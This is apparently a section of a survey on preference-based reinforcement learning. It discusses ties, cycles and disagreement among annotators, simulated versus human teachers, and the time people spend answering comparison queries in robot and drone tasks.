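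People do decline to pick a winner when they are allowed to. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a drone to fly repeated vertical loops using one person's comparisons of simulated flights. The person called 76 of the 1,064 pairs a tie and answered "I can't tell" for another 64, so about 13% of the pairs had no winner. The hand-written reward for the same manoeuvre never produced a tie.

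Incomparable options, such as two cancer treatments that trade tumour size against toxicity, are easy to mistake for ties. If the two treatments were tied, the slightest improvement to one would make it the better choice. A doctor who finds them incomparable still couldn't choose after such an improvement. No single score can represent this, because two equal scores stop being equal as soon as one changes.

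Of the algorithms in the survey, only the one by Busa-Fekete's group can handle incomparable pairs. It gives each trajectory half a win, as it would for a tie. Wirth and colleagues suggest learning a utility with several dimensions instead, which would give a set of policies with different trade-offs. The drone annotator's 64 "can't tell" answers may include some incomparable pairs, but the annotator could also have found those clips confusing.

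### Cycles and changing standards

A total order also rules out cycles. These can occur when a person compares three mountain-car runs in pairs and prefers the run in each pair that does better on at least two of three criteria.

| Run | Height | Speed | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| C | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Suppose a person compares runs on speed, height and smoothness, and always prefers the run that is better on two of the three. B beats A on speed and smoothness, C beats B on height and smoothness, and A beats C on height and speed. No utility function can represent this cycle. If a logistic model is fitted to these three answers in equal numbers, the best fit gives all three runs the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair, the same prediction it would make for someone who guesses. Repeating the questions would reveal the difference,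 because someone who guesses would change about half of their answers.

A simulated expert that compares returns can prefer trajectories in a cycle only by making mistakes, but policies with random outcomes can form a cycle even when the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose three policies have returns that are equally likely to be 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of nine pairings. Busa-Fekete's group ranked policies by their total share of wins, so these three would tie.

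An expert's standards can also change during training. The expert may at first prefer any mountain car that climbs a little higher. Once every car reaches the top, the expert may start to care about smooth driving and would reverse some earlier answers. This breaks the assumption that all the answers reflect one fixed utility. Akrour and colleagues mention changes in the expert's preferences, or in their understanding of the task, as a reason to let δ vary. A varying δ helps the agent tolerate contradictions, but old answers still count as much as new ones. If 30 answers follow the old standard and 10 follow the new one, the learned utility will usually reflect the old standard. Giving recent answers more weight would help, but the agent would then also discount old answers that are still valid.

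Measuring how often people's answers form cycles or shift over time requires repeated questions. Merk and colleagues report how often their annotator agreed with a reward, which doesn't show whether either happened.

### Differences between people

When several people share the labelling, the agent usually treats their answers as if they all wanted the same thing. Suppose six out of ten people want a delivery robot to hurry, four want it to keep well away from pedestrians, and all ten are certain. If 60% of the answers favour the faster run, the logistic model with β = 1 gives that run an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The agent therefore treats the other 40% as errors by judges who overlooked a slight advantage, when those answers come from four people who want something different and would strongly dislike the result.

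Zhou and Biyik used an error-free simulated expert in their main experiments, but they also tried their method on crowd-sourced human labels. They suspect that those labels mixed several patterns of preference, which methods designed for a single annotator may be unable to capture. This is plausible, but they left methods for several annotators to future work.

Programs can also imitate differences between people. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), scripted users give different weights to several descriptors of how a simulated robot moves, and random errors change 16% or 28% of their labels. Such users can test whether an algorithm copes with varied preferences, but they can't show how much real preferences vary, because the researchers chose the range.

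### What people judge when they compare clips

A simulated expert that compares returns adds up the reward at every step, including reward for things not visible on screen. People judge what they see, and they may care about things the reward leaves out.

Holk, Marta and Leite (2024), in *PREDILECT*, let people explain their choices between clips of a robot moving along a corridor among pedestrians. One person wrote that the preferred robot "was less close to hitting a human/wall and moved at a slower pace". In another example, a person preferred one run but complained that the robot had come unnecessarily close to a group of people. An agent trained only on the choice will give the close approach some of the credit. Holk and colleagues therefore used a language model to pick out the features each explanation mentioned, such as speed or distance to people. Their method then finds the part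 of the run where each feature was highest or lowest and raises or lowers the learned reward there.

Some qualities, such as smoothness, are also hard to express as a sum of rewards for single steps, because they depend on how one movement follows another. Wirth and colleagues warn that dividing a utility into such rewards requires the expert's judgement to depend only on the states and actions as the agent describes them. An expert who sees more than the agent's sensors record can easily break this condition.

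The drone study by Merk and colleagues shows how far a person's preferences can diverge from a hand-written reward. Excluding ties, the annotator agreed with the reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The annotator had designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement.

Merk and colleagues blame the reward. Its three parts encourage movement around a circle, penalise leaving the circle's plane, and penalise jerky commands. The annotator judged smoothness, timing and the overall look of the manoeuvre, and couldn't see the drone's energy use or exact rotation rates. The camera angle also matters. From the side, for example, it would be hard to notice the drone drifting towards the viewer, which the reward penalises.

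Some of the disagreement could still be ordinary noise. If all of it were, with the same error rate on every pair, each answer would provide only about 0.03 bits of information about the reward, or about 31 bits for all 924. Yet the policy trained on these answers flew the loops both in simulation and on a real drone, which suggests the annotator was following their own standard fairly consistently. This isn't proof, because mistakes confined to close pairs would have left the agent with more information than errors spread evenly across all pairs. Showing the annotator some pairs twice would have measured the noise directly.

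### Imperfect simulated teachers since 2021

Lee and colleagues tried to make simulated experts more human in their 2021 benchmark, B-Pref. Its six "teachers" each calculate their answers from the true reward.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher return |
| Stoc | Follows the logistic model with β = 1 |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
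| Skip | Discards the pair if both returns are too low |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

For the Myopic teacher, each step counts 10% less than the one after it, so a step 20 steps before the end counts 12% as much as the last one.

Lee and colleagues tested two deep methods, then among the best, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers, and a 10% error rate was enough to cause trouble.

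On the four-legged Quadruped, the hardest of the walking tasks, the Skip and Equal teachers led to better results than the Oracle. The Oracle picks a winner even when the difference is negligible, which may push the agent to find a distinction that doesn't matter. Ties were useful too. When the agent chose the pairs it was least certain about, the Equal teacher declared more ties than under other selection methods, but the agent still earned higher returns.

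B-Pref clearly improved on testing with error-free answers alone, but its teachers cover only some of the ways people differ from the Oracle. They all share one unchanging reward, so they can't disagree about the goal or revise their standards. Each has a single flaw, although other researchers can combine the flaws. The Stoc teacher's reliability also depends on the scale of the reward. With β = 1, it answers correctly 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, but multiplying all the rewards by 10 raises that to 99.995% without changing the task.

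Later simulations made errors depend on what the clips showed. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made errors more likely when two clips were similar, or when the robots in them used very different amounts of force. They tested error rates of 10% to 40% on three simulated walking and running robots and three robot-arm tasks. A leading method for filtering out wrong labels did much worse in some of these settings than with random errors, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. This is probably because a filter detects answers that don't fit the overall pattern, and systematic errors form a pattern of their own. On the two-legged Walker, however, the force-related errors were easier to filter out than random ones.

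One of Li and colleagues' models flips every label among the pairs whose predicted returns are closest. This is harsher than it looks, because a person who can't tell two clips apart would still be right about half the time, while this simulated expert is always wrong on those pairs. They also used language models as teachers and found that the teachers' errors resembled the feature-dependent kind. They take this as a sign that such errors are realistic, but the experiments included no human judges.

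### Where human and simulated labels agree

Human and simulated labels can lead to similar performance in control tasks. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of a simulated arm instead of comparing them. Agents trained on simulated ratings did only slightly better than agents trained on the human ones. However, the participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would rate similarly.

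Telling judges what to look for can make human labels look closer to simulated ones than they would be in ordinary use. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that, for several reused sets of human labels, experts in the field compared the clips according to specific criteria. Like the contractors in the 2017 study, these experts may have already known from their instructions much of what the reward measures.

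With clear instructions, people can follow a reward closely. The user study in *CRED* (2026) defined the true reward in its instructions, telling participants, for example, that a robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. In a tabletop robot arm task, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97. Two other methods that also used human answers reached only 0.75 and 0.51, so the choice of method made a large difference on this task.

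Simulated people may also be good enough for comparing algorithms. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested this with a different kind of feedback, in which a person steps in when a robot goes wrong. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two robot-arm tasks. A simulated supervisor that stepped in according to the robot's progress ranked the algorithms in the same order as the participants did. Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck, although very good and very bad algorithms would stand out under almost any supervisor. The match also depended on the rule for when the simulated supervisor stepped in, and nobody has shown that the result carries over to comparisons of clips.

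Agents trained on human and simulated labels can perform similarly even when the labels often differ. In the study by Merk and colleagues, a drone learned to fly loops from human labels and from labels calculated from the reward, although the two sets disagreed on almost 40% of the pairs, excluding ties. Scoring an agent with the task's own reward also favours simulated labels. An agent that gave up a little return to move more smoothly would score lower, even if everyone who watched it preferred the result.

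## The human effort that query counts left unmeasured

A simulated expert answers instantly and without tiring, so researchers who used one had little reason to record more than the number of answers. That number is a poor measure of a person's effort. One comparison may take a few seconds, while another may take most of a minute and then require the person to carry a robot back to its starting position.

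### A formula for the expert's time

Suppose the agent asks Q different questions and shows m new demonstrations for each. Let L be the time it takes to watch one demonstration, r the time to reset the robot after it, and d the time to decide. Let w be the wait while the agent prepares a question, and k the number of times it asks each one. The expert's total time is then

T = Q · [w + k · (m · (L + r) + d)].

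Most papers report only the number of queries, Q. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. One method asks the expert to compare randomly chosen pairs of short clips. The other searches for an informative whole run and asks the expert to compare it with the best run so far. Neither method repeats a question.

| | Short clips | Whole runs |
|---|---|---|
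| Queries (Q) | 60 | 15 |
| New demonstrations per query (m) | 2 | 1 |
| Length of a demonstration (L) | 5 s | 40 s |
| Decision (d) | 4 s | 10 s |
| Wait (w) | 0 s | 60 s |
| Total on video (r = 0) | 14 min | 27.5 min |
| Total on a robot (r = 20 s) | 54 min | 32.5 min |

On video, the whole-run method requires a quarter as many questions as the short-clip method but takes almost twice as long. On a real robot, the short-clip method takes longer because it requires 120 resets instead of 15.

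The result also depends on whether waiting counts as work. When the expert watches video, 15 of the 27.5 minutes spent on whole runs are waiting time. An expert who could do something else while waiting would spend 12.5 minutes, slightly less than on the short clips. A slow learner, though, can take far longer than a minute to find a good question.

The formula leaves out preparation, which can also be substantial. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) timed people choosing between reward functions with the help of a score based on a preference ordering. The paper acknowledges that its comparison doesn't include the time needed to produce the ordering.

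### Short clips, remembered runs and policy races

Wilson and colleagues kept L small by showing short clips. On the mountain car, their 50 selected queries contained 50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 steps of driving. APRIL needed only about 15 rankings, but these covered 16 runs of up to 1,000 steps each, or up to 16,000 steps in all. By query count, APRIL looks more than three times as efficient, but its expert may have to watch up to 16 times as much driving. The two experiments didn't train the agent to the same standard, so this doesn't show which method would take a person less time.

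Step counts are also an unreliable measure of time. Wilson's bicycle clips have 300 steps but last only a few seconds because each simulator step is very short.

In APRIL, the best run so far is always one of the two options, so the expert has to watch only one new run per question. This halves the viewing and resetting but not the decision time or the wait, so the expert's burden falls by less than the half that Akrour and colleagues claim. The saving also depends on the expert remembering the best run. If they watched it ten questions ago, they may want to see it again, which would cancel the saving.

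Active query selection reduces the number of queries, but the person has to wait longer while the algorithm chooses them. On the acrobot and bicycle tasks, Wilson's selected queries did little better than random ones, so a person would have gained little from the extra computation.

Policy racing, the method of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, uses comparisons much more freely. Each generation of their evolutionary search has seven candidate policies, and a race picks the best three. In each round, the program runs every policy still in the race once more and compares the new run with the other policies' runs. After n runs each, two policies have met in n² comparisons. The program declares one of them better when its share of wins differs from one half by more than

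c = √(ln(2K²N/δ) / 2n),

where K is the number of policies, N the maximum number of runs for each, and δ the accepted risk of a mistake. In the cancer experiment K was 7, δ was 0.2 and N could rise to 100. At N = 100, even a policy that wins every comparison needs 22 runs to prove itself, which means 484 comparisons with a single rival. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe refinements that lower this number.

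Seven policies form 21 pairs, so each generation takes 189 comparisons with three runs per policy and 210,000 with 100 runs. In the 2014 version of the work, learning continued for 10,000 simulated treatments, which would require between 90,000 and 3 million comparisons if the program settled no pair early.

The total is so high partly because the method has no utility function to carry information from one policy to another. Wirth and colleagues point out that it needs new preferences for each pair of policies. They also criticise exhaustive designs for ignoring that a preference may take more effort to obtain than a trajectory.

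A doctor could replace the simulated expert without making 3 million decisions, because the simulated expert uses only survival, highest toxicity and final tumour size. The doctor could record these once per patient and let a program make the comparisons. That would still mean reviewing 10,000 patients, and a doctor who could state the rule for comparing patients would not need to answer comparisons. Busa-Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert would be costly and suggest training a model to answer some of the queries.

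| Design | Reported count | Who answered | Human time or workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues: short clips, selected queries | 50, matching over 500 random ones (mountain car) | Program | Not measured |
| APRIL: reuse of the best run, selected queries | About 15 per task | Program | Not measured |
| Akrour and colleagues, e-puck robot: the same design | 5 | The authors | No figures; demonstrations took almost all the running time |
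| Busa-Fekete and colleagues: racing | 10,000 treatments; comparisons not reported | Program | Not measured |

### How long people take to answer

Researchers in human-robot interaction were already measuring answer times by then. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach three kitchen skills to a humanoid robot called Simon, which asked three types of question. In a label query, it performed a movement and asked whether that was a correct way to do the task. In a demonstration query, it asked the person to show the skill from a new starting position. In a feature query, it asked about one aspect of the skill, such as whether a bottle had to start at a certain angle.

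| Type of query | Time to ask | Time to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 17.4 s |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 31.4 s |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 16.7 s |

Label queries are the closest to preference queries, although the person sees only one movement and answers yes or no. Watching the robot took up about 80% of the time spent on a label query. If the same figures held for comparing two new movements, a person would watch for 28 seconds and then answer in about three. Shortening the demonstrations would therefore save much more time than making the decision easier.

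The figures depend on how fast Simon moved and spoke. Each type of query was also used with only one skill, so the label times all come from pouring cereal.

More recent studies show how much the time per comparison varies. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), people took an average of 12 minutes and 43 seconds to make 40 comparisons between vibration signals, or about 19 seconds each, including replays. They rated their workload at only 3.7 out of 20 on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels.

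A similar number of comparisons tired the participants in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026). Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of an assistive robot and compared settings such as its speed and how close it came. The full set had 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had completed about 41, at 44 seconds each. At that rate, all 153 would have taken almost two hours.

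A questionnaire about the same settings took just over four minutes, and open-ended feedback in the participants' own words took just over six. Participants found the open-ended feedback less demanding than the comparisons on every scale of the NASA-TLX. One participant, who did the comparisons first, was still severely fatigued during the next method. The comparisons covered every pair of settings, so active selection would have needed fewer. Shankar and colleagues believe that even active selection would be too demanding for these users, but they didn't test this.

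People who can move a robot's arm can often teach it by demonstrating instead of comparing. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared the workload ratings of 12 people who answered preference queries with those of 12 people in an earlier study who guided a robot's arm by hand. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower for the queries, with no sign of extra mental effort. These results support the field's early assumption that comparing is easier than demonstrating, although much of the physical difference is unsurprising because answering a query doesn't involve moving a heavy arm.

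A fair test of two ways of collecting preferences would give each the same amount of human time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) did this with experts, who used each of two tools for seven three-minute rounds. One tool showed behaviours in pairs, and the other let the expert compare whole groups. The group tool produced more preferences, and the experts rated it more efficient and more useful. The researchers also counted the preferences that contradicted a known reward, which matters because a faster tool may encourage careless answers.

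Time would also be a better measure for methods that ask for more than a choice. In simulated tests by Holk and colleagues, an agent learned faster from 200 comparisons with explanations than from 400 without. This would save a person time only if answering a query with an explanation took less than twice as long as answering without one. Holk and colleagues didn't report how long each answer took.

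### Whether informative questions are harder

The most useful questions aren't necessarily the hardest, even though an agent learns most when it can't predict the answer. It may be unable to predict an answer because it doesn't know the expert's goal, or because the two runs are almost equally good.

Suppose the agent considers two utilities equally likely. Under one, the expert prefers run A with probability 95%, and under the other, run B with probability 95%. The agent can't predict the answer, but the expert will find the question easy, and the answer gives the agent 0.71 bits on average. If the probabilities are 55%, the agent is just as unsure, but the expert is almost guessing and the answer gives only 0.007 bits, about a hundredth as much. A third kind of question, in which the expert clearly prefers A under both utilities, is easy to answer but gives the agent no information. The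 agent should therefore look for questions that are easy for the expert but whose answers it can't predict.

Query by disagreement, one of Wilson and colleagues' two selection methods, tries to make comparisons easier by choosing clips that differ clearly. They argue that judging similar clips is difficult and error-prone. Their paper's only direct evidence is their own observation that clips in the random queries for the mountain car and cart-pole tended to be hard to tell apart, and no person judged those clips in an experiment.

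The simulated expert can't supply the missing evidence, because its formula makes similar clips hard to compare. The expert's reliability depends on how much closer one clip is to the target policy than the other, and this difference can't exceed the distance between the two clips. Dissimilar clips can be hard to compare too. If clip A matches the target policy's actions only in the first five steps and clip B only in the last five, the clips differ at every step but are about equally far from the target, so the expert's answer is close to random. It is plausible that people find dissimilar clips easier to compare, but the difference alone doesn't guarantee an easy question.

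In the study by Cakmak and Thomaz, 13 of the 18 participants thought the feature queries were the smartest, while 10 found the label queries the easiest to answer. The differences in ease were not statistically significant. No learning algorithm used the answers, so the study does not show which type of query would have taught the robot most. Four participants had trouble understanding the first feature query, which suggests that a clever question can waste time if the robot asks it badly.

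*CRED* provides clearer evidence that how a method chooses its queries affects how hard they are to answer. Participants answered six queries per task for each of three methods. They found CRED's queries easier to judge and reported a median workload of 1.83 for CRED, compared with 2.33 and 2.67 for the other two methods.

Other selection methods may not do as well. One recent deep method uses random pairs from the agent's latest behaviour, and Akrour asks whether people would find these hard to rank. The concern is reasonable because runs of the same policy may look much alike.

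People may also refuse to answer a question, which then takes time without adding to the count of answers. Cakmak and Thomaz report from earlier work that teachers sometimes ignored questions they thought were bad and didn't enjoy being asked questions constantly. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz tried robots that asked questions on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only on explicit request.

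### A few dozen answers from one person

In 2013, Akrour and colleagues wrote that, to be usable, preference-based learning should need "of the order of a few dozen preference judgments". They cited no user study for this figure. It has held up fairly well as a rough target for one person, but only for demonstrations that take some time to watch.

At the rates measured since then, 40 comparisons could take two to three minutes with the one- to two-second clips of the 2017 deep-network study, 13 minutes with vibrations, or half an hour with Shankar's robot videos. That half hour was already too much for people with severe motor impairments, but a healthy adult judging very short clips could probably manage several hundred comparisons. Akrour's later objection that 500 answers are unrealistic also depends on how long each answer takes. They would take 25 to 42 minutes at the 2017 rate, but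 about six hours at the rate in Shankar's study.

The number of queries used to train a policy can also differ from the number each person answers. Holk and colleagues asked each participant only 20 questions, in a session that took about 25 minutes including the tutorial and survey, and pooled the answers of 20 people to get 400 preferences for each version of their method. Pooling reduces each person's work, but the robot learns a compromise between 20 people. If the robot has to suit one user, that user has to supply all the answers, and may have to supply more whenever the task changes.
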